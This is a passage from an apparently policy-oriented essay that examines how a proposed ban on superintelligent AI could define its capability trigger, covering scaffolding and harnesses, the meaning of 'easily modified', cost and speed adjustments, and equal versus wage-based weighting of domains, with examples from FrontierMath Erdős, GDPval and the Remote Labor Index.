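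Reynolds would disagree about governance. He recommends scoring systems with degraded or minimal scaffolding, so a system that scores 90% fully equipped and 45% without its aids would count as 45%. He worries that contorted systems fail suddenly in use. That matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy one, but his method would often give the wrong answer for a halt trigger, because people who want a powerful system will leave its aids switched on.

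His test does have a use here. Files fill up and databases contain mistakes, so a system that fails when 30% of its documents are missing or corrupted is less capable in practice than its best score suggests. An examiner could check for this by keeping the scaffolding in place and damaging it in these ordinary ways. There is also a case for removing an aid that the authorities could reliably switch off in an emergency, such as a feature that runs only on one company's servers. That reasoning doesn't apply to an open-source harness that thousands of people have copied, because the authorities could not recall it.

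### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as Sanders and Casar summarise it, would count at least some tools and scaffolding that a system doesn't yet have. It covers a system that has the banned capabilities or "can easily be modified to exhibit" them. Without this clause, a developer could comply by shipping a model with its memory turned off and leaving customers to turn it on.

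One question in interpreting the clause is whether adding scaffolding counts as modifying a system. If the "system" is only the model, a new harness leaves it unchanged, and the clause covers little beyond further training. Changing two settings around Astra raised its score by 36 points at maximum effort without altering the model. A definition that excluded such gains would defeat much of the clause's purpose, so it makes more sense to count changes to settings, tools and surrounding software as modifications.

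The other question is what "easily" means. A legislature could define it by cost, time, skill or public availability.

Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning, a short round of further training, typically cost less than 1% of what the original training did. If a law used 1% as its limit, any modification costing up to $5 million would count as easy for a model that cost $500 million to train. But this limit rises with the price of the model, so a fixed sum would be fairer. The cost of running the modified system is separate from the cost of modifying it. For example, *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes an attempt to solve visual puzzles for under $1 each by improving the harness around a freely available model, but designing the harness is an additional cost.

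A modification could count as easy if a team of, say, five engineers could finish it in 30 days. The time limit could also depend on how quickly the government can respond. If the new federal department needed 90 days to inspect a system and order a halt, any change that took less time could push the system past the threshold before officials could act.

**Skill.** The law could ask whether a competent programmer could make the change without help from the developer's staff. Programmers vary a lot in skill, so an examiner might prefer Lehmann and Vahdati's procedure, which requires almost no human skill because the model has to build its own harness. But the procedure would miss many modifications that people could make, because harnesses developed under human direction have reached 100% on the public games with models available in mid-2026.

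**Public availability.** A change could count as easy if it needs only published code and documented settings. The Provider Adapter would qualify, since The Next Web notes that any developer can use the features behind it. The open-source toolkit from Strands Agents might also qualify; Strands Agents claims it scores 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 5. This reading is the easiest to check, but it would ignore a powerful harness that a company kept secret, and it would let a third party change a model's legal status by posting code online.

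For a ban on development, limits on cost and time seem the best combination, because the developer's own engineers have the skill to make most changes. Public availability could serve as a shortcut, since nobody has to estimate how hard a harness would be to build if the system already meets the threshold with a published one. Skill matters more once a company has released a model for anyone to download.

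### Whether every system would count

One might object that any system would meet such a definition with enough added software. For example, a spam filter connected to GPT-6 Astra could pass a law exam. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a real case, in which its designers released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves. The spam filter and Astra would get the same score with that harness.

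An examiner can catch such cases by swapping the model. Let s(M, H) be the score of model M in harness H, and let M₀ be a much weaker model. If

s(M, H) ≈ s(M₀, H)

then the harness is doing nearly all the work, and the result provides no reason to ban M. The spam filter fails this check because one could replace it with almost anything. The examiner should also use tasks that the builders of the harness have never seen, which would make the recorded moves useless.

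The results for OpenAI's models show that an easy modification doesn't lift every system to human level. Retained reasoning and compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to only 38.3%, below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, while Astra scored 99.9% with the same two features. Sol played the easier public games, so the true gap between the models is probably larger.

Still, the objection is partly right. More elaborate harnesses have taken Sol and Claude Opus 5 to 100% on the public games, so a generous definition of "easily" would cover models that look weak in the standard test. It wouldn't cover everything, because the trigger requires success in most domains, and a harness that helps with puzzle games is unlikely to make a system better at managing people.

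The law should therefore require one modification to cover the whole list. Let m be a modification, c(m) its cost, t(m) the time it takes, B and T the limits on each, and w_d(m) the modified system's win rate in domain d. With n domains, the system meets the "most domains" test if

there is some m with c(m) ≤ B and t(m) ≤ T such that w_d(m) > 50 for more than n/2 of the domains d

A looser rule would let the examiner choose a different modification for each domain and spend the full budget on each one. With nine domains and a limit of $5 million, the modifications could cost up to $45 million in total. The rule would also hide cases where an aid helps in one area and hurts in another. In Lehmann and Vahdati's study, revising the programs raised the average score on thirteen of the twenty unpractised games and lowered it on the other seven.

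### System X with memory and image tools

Suppose a memory tool raises System X's win rate in long projects from 20% to 55%, image tools raise its win rate in visual and spatial design from 40% to 60%, and its other win rates don't fall. System X now wins eight of its nine domains, or 89%. Only managing and caring for people remains below 50%.

Scoring with degraded aids, as Reynolds recommends, could give a result in between. Suppose that when the examiner partly disables the tools, the score for long projects falls to 22% and the score for design falls to 52%. Long projects would have lost 33 points, which would make the memory tool a contortion, while design would stay above 50%.

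| Treatment of the tools | Long projects (%) | Design (%) | Domains won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exclude them | 20 | 40 | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Score with partly disabled tools | 22 | 52 | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| Count them fully | 55 | 60 | 8 of 9 (89%) |

Giving professionals the same tools could change these figures again. Most project managers already keep good records, so the 55% would probably hold. A designer with the same image tools might beat System X more often. Its win rate in design could then fall back below 50%, which would leave it with seven domains.

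All of these results are above one half, so on the base list the tools don't affect whether System X meets the Ban Act's wording of 23 September, but they do on longer or differently divided lists.

| List | Without tools | With tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base list | 6 of 9 (67%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| Technical domains merged, work with people split into three | 4 of 9 (44%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Base list with three physical domains added | 6 of 12 (50%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |

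With both tools, System X wins 8/9 of the non-physical list, so it wins more than half of the total as long as the physical share is below 7/16, or about 44%. Without them, the limit was 25%. A developer who escaped the ban because the list included many physical domains could therefore lose that protection when somebody writes a good memory tool. If the physical share were 54%, the on-site share of American wages, System X would win about 41% of the total and remain legal even with both tools.

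## Adjusting the comparison for cost and speed

Scaffolding lets a system run for longer and make more attempts, and both cost money. The base case for System X leaves out cost and speed, so a win counts the same whether it took a minute and a dollar or a month and a million dollars. To include them, an examiner has to choose a budget of time and money, because a system may beat a professional on one budget and lose on another.

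### Two curves

Let S_d(b, t) be the quality of the system's work in domain d when it has b dollars and t hours, and H_d(b, t) the quality of the human's work. Both vary from one attempt to the next, so the win rate is a probability that depends on the budget:

w_d(b, t) = 100 × P[ S_d(b, t) > H_d(b, t) ]

Quality can also be plotted against money, with time held fixed. The system's curve rises almost at once, since a few cents buy an answer. The human curve stays at zero until the budget covers enough of somebody's time to do anything useful. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gives the example of a software engineer who earns $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging, while GPT-5 would cost $1 to $10 if it could do the same task. On a budget of $10, the system does better because that is too little to hire the engineer. At $100, the result depends on which of them is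 better at debugging, and at $10,000 a team of engineers might overtake the system. "Better than humans" would then be true only for budgets below the point where the curves cross.

An AI system can also trail people on a small budget and catch up only on a large one. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles. If a person paid $30 an hour needed ten minutes for a puzzle, the human price would be $5, far too little to run o3 at that setting. A larger budget wouldn't help a person who had already solved the puzzle, but it could let the system catch up.

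Human and AI performance can also be plotted against time. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) gave people and AI agents the same tasks from several occupations. The people charged an average of $24.79 per task. On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. Leaving out failures prevents an agent from looking fast because it gave up early, but it also removes the tasks that were too hard for the agents, where extra speed would not have produced a finished job.

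### What the definitions require

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, defines high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that did every task better than humans but at twice the price would not qualify. The published wording of the Ban Act, S. 2938 and the Future of Life Institute's statement doesn't mention cost. The sponsors' phrase "performance and capabilities" suggests that a system that can do something only at great expense would count, since it still has the capability. Google DeepMind's proposed test against large expert groups limits the system's time but not its spending.

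Hendrycks and colleagues make speed one of their ten domains. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 3 out of 10 on it, although GPT-5's total score was more than twice GPT-4's. The domain covers simple operations such as reacting to a signal and moving a pointer, so a system can score poorly on it and still finish office work much faster than a person.

Making speed a domain also risks counting it twice. Long-term memory retrieval includes naming common objects rapidly, visual processing includes the speed of scanning a complex scene, and auditory processing includes holding a conversation without long delays. A slow system can lose points in all three and again under speed. If the examiner also sets time limits in the other domains, slowness could lower its score in all ten domains.

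Burnell and colleagues would measure speed across all the faculties rather than treat it as a separate one, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking. That suits a halt trigger better, because speed then matters only where it affects the result. A self-driving car that recognises a hazard too late has failed, but a contract that arrives in one minute is seldom more useful than one that arrives in ten.

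### FrontierMath Erdős

A benchmark that Epoch AI released in September 2026 shows how much a result can depend on the budget. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tests AI systems on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 that were still open in August. He included only conjectures for which a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The AI must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets software check proofs.

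Each of five models attempted each of the 68 conjectures once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two. It disproved number 74, about infinite graphs, in 15 hours for $218, and proved number 126, about the prime factors of sums, in 16 hours for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

Even the score of two depended on which prices were used. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the test software used Sol's, which were about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 actually cost $545 to $572. During this run Astra also disproved number 1, a question Erdős first asked in 1931, but this took $405 at the correct prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it. At Sol's prices the same work would have cost a little over $200, and Astra would have scored three. Adamczewski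 and Bloom acknowledge that Astra might have paced itself differently if it had known its true remaining budget.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, many of them on larger budgets.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 |
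| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 |

Across all attempts, Astra resolved five conjectures. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total cost at over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Astra therefore solved two and a half times as many conjectures for about eleven times the money. This is only a rough guide to how its results change with spending, because the budgets and settings varied and some of the money was spent solving the same conjectures again. Another 172 attempts, on 56 of the remaining conjectures, all failed.

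By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, many of them in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The page doesn't give the cost of these outside solutions, so they can't be plotted on the curve.

There is no human curve because Epoch AI didn't test any people. A budget of $300 buys a few hours of a mathematician's time, and most of these problems had received a great deal of attention for decades, so the human score would almost certainly be zero, compared with Astra's two. But Bloom had to choose from problems that people had failed to solve, so this comparison understates human ability. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a fairer source of problems, the First Proof project, in which mathematicians contribute questions they have solved but not published. In the project's second round, at least one of four AI systems received a passing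 grade on seven of the ten problems.

Requiring a Lean proof has the opposite effect, because it raises the AI's costs. When an OpenAI model resolved another of Erdős's conjectures, the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, whereas a human mathematician could have submitted just the 18-page written proof.

Adamczewski and Bloom estimate an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solution, which is the $300 budget divided by the 3% success rate. This figure includes the cost of failures, which reports of AI discoveries often leave out. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, makes the same point about a result that cost $2,000, and adds that the price should also include some of the cost of developing the model. thezvi also quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who wonders what human mathematicians would have achieved with the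 same resources and strong incentives. thezvi guesses that more money wouldn't help them much in the short term unless they spent it on computing. If so, extra spending barely increases what mathematicians can prove within a few months, and an AI system that keeps producing more proofs as spending rises will eventually overtake them.

### How long a cost condition would last

A legislature could add a cost condition to the trigger, so that a system counts as better only if it does the work for no more than a human would charge. Suppose a system can do a task at R times the human price, the price of that performance falls by a factor of f each year, and wages stay the same. The number of years until the prices are equal is

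ln R / ln f

Gundlach and colleagues used the cost of running models on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering between April 2024 and November 2025 to estimate how quickly prices fell. For models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. At that rate, an AI system that costs 100 times as much as a person for a task would match the person's price in two to three years. For o3 at $3,000 and a person at $5, it would take about three to four years.

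Other estimates give very different waits.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Years to parity from 100 times the human price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach and colleagues, models with the best value | 5 to 10 times | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, top scores on the science test | 31 times | 1.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lowest scores on the science test | 1.7 times | 8.7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 13 times | 1.8 |
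| Zhu, price per token | 1.7 times | 9.0 |

Token prices can mislead because a model may cost less per token but use many more tokens. Epoch AI's older figures show token prices falling between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower estimate partly to pricing the whole test. Epoch AI's thirteenfold figure is also supported by a report that tracks the cheapest way to complete tasks at a given level, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

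The slow estimate in the last row comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which builds a price index of the kind that statistical agencies use for computers. Zhu finds that the price per token, adjusted for the model's capability, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 59%. The index did not fall in the last seven months of that period. He measures prices across all the models on sale, whereas a buyer can pick the cheapest adequate one. This explains only part of the gap between his estimate and that of Gundlach and colleagues, because the cheapest models in his data also fell in price much more slowly than their figures would suggest.

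Zhu finds no clear trend in the price per completed task. One of his three series falls and the other two rise, but the uncertainty range for each includes both rising and falling prices. In the November version of his paper, he withdraws a result on this question from the first version. He had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to all the earlier months. His data also include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so he says he can't use them to test Epoch AI's estimate. The two-to-three-year wait is therefore plausible, but a law shouldn't depend on it.

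New abilities tend to be expensive at first, even as old ones become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, expects running costs to remain a burden because he thinks newer training methods help mainly by making longer and more expensive outputs useful. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level falls fast and that the data behind his argument are limited. Both could be right about different systems. If so, a cost condition would be a poor way to halt development, because it would exempt each new system for its first year or two and apply to it only after its developer had moved on to the next one.

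With a fixed budget per test, progress on the science questions was only about half as fast as it appeared with no limit. But costs rise partly because systems now attempt longer tasks, for which a human would also charge more. For example, $300 is a lot for an hour of debugging but very little for solving a problem that had been open since 1931. A cost condition should therefore compare the system's cost with what a human would charge for the same job.

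### Speed and copies

A company can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow, which it can't do with its best engineer. Epoch AI expects that millions of digital workers could operate in parallel and share what they learn. At Epoch's example prices, an hour of an engineer's time costs as much as 5 to 100 runs of GPT-5 on the same debugging task.

How much the copies help depends on whether the work is divisible. Suppose a job takes one average worker one unit of time, a share q of it can be divided among n copies, and each copy works v times as fast as that worker. Ignoring the time spent on coordination, the job takes

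T = [ (1 − q) + q/n ] / v

Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI system each work as fast as an average worker, and one human expert works three times as fast. Which finishes a job first depends on how much of the work can be split among the copies. If the job is to check a huge pile of contracts and 99% of it can be split, the copies finish in about one-thirtieth of the expert's time. If most steps depend on the one before and only 10% can be split, the expert finishes in a little over a third of the copies' time. The copies finish first only when more than about two thirds of the work can be split.

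Faster copies would change this. At v = 8.5, roughly the speed advantage in the study of agents and people, even one copy would finish before the expert. Speed helps with sequential work in a way that extra copies don't. Neither speed nor extra copies shorten the wait for cells to grow in a laboratory or for a client to reply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the extent to which AI research can run in parallel a "critical and overlooked parameter" in whether AI progress could become explosive.

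Copies can also make up for unreliability. Astra proved conjecture 548 in one of three attempts. If its true chance of success were one in three, ten independent attempts would produce at least one proof 98% of the time, and Lean would identify a correct one. No software can check a plan to reorganise a hospital ward in this way, so a manager given plans by ten copies still has to pick one. Copies also don't help much with a problem that is beyond the model, as the 172 failed attempts suggest. An examiner could let the system use as many copies as the human's fee would buy, as long as it selects and submits a single answer itself.

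### When a trigger should ignore cost

A cost condition makes sense if the worry is unemployment, because an employer won't replace a translator with a system that costs 100 times her salary to run.

Some harms need only one success. An attacker who finds a way into a power company's network can use it at once, and anyone can copy the design of a dangerous virus for almost nothing. Let c be the cost of an attempt, p its chance of success and B the attacker's budget. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

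1 − (1 − p)^(B/c)

With a 1% chance of success per attempt, $10,000 per attempt and $5 million to spend, the attacker has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. In a test with one attempt each, the same system would look much worse than a specialist who usually succeeds. The formula assumes that nobody notices the first few hundred failures, which is more realistic for work on the attacker's own computers than for break-ins.

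The same applies to research towards more capable AI. Once a developer discovers a better training method, it can use that method in every later model, so the discovery may be worth far more than a human researcher's salary.

A cost condition would also be easy to evade if it relied on list prices, because the developer sets them. A company could keep its system legal by charging outsiders more than a professional would charge, while its own staff used the system at cost. The examiner would need to know what the computing itself costs.

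However, ignoring cost completely would go too far. A simple program that tries every possible proof in order would eventually find any proof that exists, and nobody thinks such a program should trigger a halt. A generous spending cap would exclude it. For domains where one success is enough for harm, the cap could be what a government or large company might spend on something it badly wanted, perhaps $10 million per result. For managing and caring for people, where the work is ongoing, a better limit is the cost of hiring a human to do it.

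Tests with generous budgets are expensive, but not compared with training a leading model. Epoch AI's attempts on the Erdős conjectures cost over $220,000 for one model, and they covered only part of one domain. Spending the same amount on each of System X's nine domains would come to about $2 million.

### System X on a human's budget

Suppose System X wins 70% of comparisons in scientific research by running hundreds of attempts at each question, which costs 20 times a professional's fee. If the examiner limits its spending to the professional's fee, its win rate in research falls to 45%. Its win rates in the other domains stay on the same side of 50%, so System X wins five of nine domains, or 56%.

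| Budget | Scientific research (%) | Domains won | More than half? | At least two thirds? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 70 | 6 of 9 (67%) | yes | yes |
| The professional's fee | 45 | 5 of 9 (56%) | yes | no |

System X still meets the wording of 23 September, but by a smaller margin. Adding physical work as a tenth domain would leave it ahead in exactly half of the domains, which is not "most". It now wins more than half of the list only if physical work makes up less than 10% of it, compared with 25% before the adjustment.

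This result might not last long. If prices fall by a factor of five to ten a year, the work that gave System X its 70% in research will cost no more than a professional's fee within about one to two years. System X would then be back at six of the nine domains, even if its abilities had not improved.

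## Weighting domains equally or by economic value

When an examiner counts domains, a win in mathematics matters as much as a win in managing and caring for people, although far more people earn a living from the second. The alternative is to give each domain its own weight. Let ω_d be the weight of domain d as a share of the total, so that all the weights add up to 1. Let y_d be 1 if the system beats the human in that domain and 0 if it doesn't. The weighted share that the system wins is

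S = Σ ω_d y_d

and "most" means that S is more than one half.

A plain count gives each of n domains the weight ω_d = 1/n, so an examiner who counts has also chosen weights. Each of the nine domains on System X's base list gets a weight of 1/9.

### The case for equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted their ten domains equally to prioritise breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. With nine equal domains, a system must outperform humans in five to pass. With unequal weights, it might need only two or three if those carried enough weight, which would be odd to describe as "most domains". The Ban Act refers to domains and not to their value, so a plain count is also the more natural reading.

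Equal weights also leave nothing to bargain over once the list of domains is fixed. With unequal weights, no fact settles whether law should count for 12% or 15%, so a developer whose system is good at law can always argue for the lower figure. Under equal weights, people can still bargain over the list, since splitting mathematics into three domains triples its weight. Equal weights therefore work best if somebody fixes the list before anyone knows how the systems will score.

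### Abilities on which others depend

Reynolds argues that equal weights aren't neutral, because they imply that all abilities matter equally. A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on storing long-term memories gets nine points out of a hundred for the two domains, as does one that scores 90% on general knowledge and zero on speed. Reynolds considers the memory failure much worse, because a slow system can still learn, while one that retains nothing can't build on its experience.

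He would give more weight to abilities that are central, and he distinguishes several ways of being central. Other abilities may need this one in order to develop, they may get worse when it is damaged, or the whole system may become more stable when it improves. Measuring the last two would require experiments that weaken or strengthen one ability at a time. Until somebody runs them on AI systems, he proposes a provisional weight for each ability i:

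ω_i = λg_i + (1 − λ)s_i

Here g_i reflects how closely the ability tracks the general factor in human intelligence tests, and s_i is a judgment about how much other abilities depend on that ability. Each is scaled to add up to 1 across the ten domains. λ lies between 0.6 and 0.9, so most of the weight comes from the human data. Reynolds gives one illustrative set of weights, which can be applied to the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5.

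| Ability | Equal weight (%) | Reynolds's weight (%) | GPT-5's score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 10 | 14 | 70 |
| General knowledge | 10 | 13 | 90 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 13 | 100 |
| Working memory | 10 | 12 | 40 |
| Reading and writing | 10 | 12 | 100 |
| Visual processing | 10 | 8 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 10 | 8 | 60 |
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 10 | 7 | 40 |
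| Speed | 10 | 6 | 30 |

GPT-5's total rises from 57% with equal weights to about 64% with Reynolds's, even though he objected that equal weights overrate systems without long-term memory, which GPT-5 lacks. The total rises because his weights cut memory storage from 10% to 7%. If an examiner followed his argument by giving storage 30% and dividing the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. The weights in the table mostly reflect which abilities go together in people, rather than which abilities an AI system can't do without.

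Reynolds treats his figures as provisional. He wants evaluators to publish the equal-weight score alongside the range from varying λ, for example 58% with equal weights and 52–61% with the others. If the two differ by less than five points, the choice of weights made little difference. A difference of more than ten points suggests a jagged profile. GPT-5's difference of seven points falls in between.

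A range is useful to a researcher, but a legal trigger needs a yes or no answer. If the range includes the cut-off, the law has to specify which sets of weights are reasonable and whether all of them must put the system above the cut-off, which favours the developer, or just one, which favours caution.

### Weighting by simplicity

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of machine intelligence in 2007 that needs no human data to set its weights. It adds up a system's performance across every environment that a computer could simulate, and gives simpler environments more weight:

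Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ

V_μ is the system's expected reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Nobody can compute this sum exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for every environment. Ruling out a shorter program means knowing what every shorter candidate would eventually do, and no method can identify all the candidates that never finish. One can approximate K, but the weights would still be poorly suited to a halt trigger. A hospital ward takes a much longer program to simulate than a simple board game, and a difference of just 20 bits makes the ward's weight about a million times smaller.

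### Economic value as a weight

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted by METR. "Most" could mean more than half of the kinds of work that people pay for, counting each kind equally, or it could mean the kinds that make up more than half of what people spend on work, which requires weighting each kind by economic value. The charter doesn't specify how to measure that value.

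METR also lists definitions that don't compare AI with humans, such as AI that generates $100 billion in profits or raises world economic growth to 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues object to treating economic value as a sign of general intelligence, since a narrow technology like the iPhone can earn billions. This objection applies less to the charter's wording, which requires a system to outperform people across most work, however much money it makes.

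In 2026 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, listed the charter's phrase among rival definitions of AGI that systems with uneven abilities might meet at very different times. Another definition on her list, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", also comes from OpenAI.

Turning wages into weights takes some work, because governments record pay by occupation and one occupation can involve several domains. A nurse cares for patients but also writes reports. Let W_i be the total wages of occupation i, and let s_id be the share of its work that belongs to domain d. Then

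ω_d = Σ W_i s_id / Σ W_i

with both sums running over all occupations. The O*NET database can supply rough values of s_id, because it rates how frequent, important and relevant each task is.

Weighting domains by wages has one advantage: splitting a domain doesn't change its total weight. If mathematics accounts for 2% of all wages, algebra, geometry and probability together also account for 2%. An examiner could no longer get the verdict they want by adding near-copies of a domain in which the system beats humans. Splitting would still matter if the system beat humans in some of the parts and lost to them in others.

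### GDPval

The largest test of AI on economically valuable work is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total wages, as long as at least 60% of the work is digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

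Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a design drawing. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. They spent more than an hour on each comparison. The style sometimes still revealed which work was the AI's, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

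In the first results, experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, and GPT-5's in 39%. In updated results, several later models passed 50% and the best reached roughly 74%. These figures include ties, so they fit "match or exceed" better than "exceed".

The newest models are also more efficient at the same tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, reports that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task at maximum effort, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A turn is one round in which the model acts and receives a result. The number of turns does not show how often Astra beats a professional.

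GDPval weights occupations equally in its headline result, despite its name. Wages determine which occupations are included, but each one contributes five of the 220 tasks, so a concierge's work counts as much as a software developer's. Patwardhan and colleagues priced each task by multiplying the hours it takes by the median wage. Weighting tasks by this price would probably have lowered the first results, because win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

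GDPval also leaves out much of what managers and carers do. It has no physical tasks, no tasks that depend on communication between people, and few that require unwritten knowledge. Its instructions include all the necessary background, whereas employees often have to work out what the problem is. When the researchers shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can produce a manager's documents, but poor evidence that it can manage.

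### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is based on jobs people had already done instead of national statistics. It contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, who supplied the client's brief, the input files, the finished work and the price. The work includes architecture, product design, video games, audio editing and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average and were worth about $144,000 in total.

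Three evaluators compared the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. They agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for the experts in GDPval, probably because most of the AI's failures were easy to see. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and some floor plans didn't match the client's sketches.

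The agents of October 2025 failed nearly everything. Because every project had a price, the results can be weighted equally or by value.

| Agent | Projects completed (%) | Value completed | Share of total value (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manus | 2.5 | $1,720 | 1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1 | $858 | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1 | $1,280 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7 | $1,180 | 0.8 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3 | $520 | 0.4 |
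| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8 | $210 | 0.1 |

Every agent scores lower when the projects are weighted by price, because the ones it completed were cheaper than average. Weighting also changes the ranking, because Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 but GPT-5's were worth more in total. The agents completed so few projects that one expensive project could reverse the order again.

These figures are a year old, so they don't measure the current level. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues already saw steady progress when they asked evaluators which of two AI attempts came closer to success.

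### Why the two benchmarks disagree

GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons on GDPval and completed 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks compare AI with professionals on paid work, and their results came out in the same month.

Length probably explains much of the gap. An average project in the index takes about as long as four GDPval tasks. If a project consisted of four such tasks, and GPT-5 had an independent 39% chance of doing each one well enough, it would complete the project only 2.3% of the time (0.39⁴). The close match with 1.7% is partly luck, because the projects aren't made up of GDPval tasks and failures are rarely independent. But the calculation shows how a respectable success rate on single tasks can become a very low one on whole projects.

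The type of work differs too. Much of GDPval consists of office documents, which language models are good at. The index contains more design, animation and sound, where an agent has to look at or listen to its own work and correct it. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to do this. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and charts made with code.

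Mazeika and colleagues interpret GDPval as evidence that AI can help workers with tasks common to many professions, such as writing and web searches, but not that it can complete whole projects alone. That seems right. The "highly autonomous" systems in OpenAI's charter ought to finish the job without help, so the index is the closer test of OpenAI's definition. But the index leaves out tutoring, project management and any other work that needs a conversation with the client or a team, and it covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Freelance projects are also a small and unusual part of the economy, since most paid workers have an employer.

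A law that adopted "most economically valuable work" without naming a test would give the examiner a lot of discretion. A system that scored 74% on GDPval might seem to meet the definition while still failing most freelance projects.

### What wages leave out

Wages measure scarcity as well as importance. Sewage workers earn a tiny share of a city's wages, but the city would soon be uninhabitable without them. Their pay depends on what it costs to hire one more worker, which is low if many people can do the job. It doesn't reflect what the city would lose if all of them stopped. GDP is also an imperfect measure of importance. For example, rent adds to the real estate sector's contribution to GDP, even though it isn't anyone's wage.

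The seriousness of this objection depends on the trigger's purpose. If a legislature fears mass unemployment, wages are the right measure, because they are the income that people would lose. A legislature worried about catastrophe should instead weight each domain by the danger that AI ability in it would create, regardless of how scarce the skill is.

Weighting by economic value gives unpaid work no weight. A nursery worker's care for a child counts towards the total, but a parent's care for the same child at home does not. If two neighbours paid each other to mind their children, childcare would gain weight even though nobody's work had changed. A statistician could value unpaid hours at the cost of hiring someone, but that cost would depend on whether the substitute was a babysitter or a trained teacher.

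Counting unpaid care could change the result substantially. Suppose a system outperforms humans in domains that account for 55% of wages, but not in care. If unpaid care were worth a fifth as much as all paid work, including it would reduce the system's share to 55/120, or 46%, which is less than half.

Banking might also be several times as important to one country's economy as to its neighbour's, so the same system could be illegal in one country and legal in the other. An international agreement could use world totals, but rich countries would then dominate them, because an hour of nursing would count ten times as much where nurses earn ten times as much. Weighting domains by hours worked would avoid this and reduce the scarcity problem, since an hour of cleaning would count as much as an hour of banking.

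### Weights that move as AI improves

The most damaging objection to weighting domains by economic value is that a successful AI system changes the weights used to judge it. Morris and colleagues note that the economic value of tasks varies with time and place, and say that advanced AI will probably affect it profoundly. If a system translates better and more cheaply than people, translators' pay will tend to fall. Translation then has less weight, so the system gets less credit for outperforming people at it.

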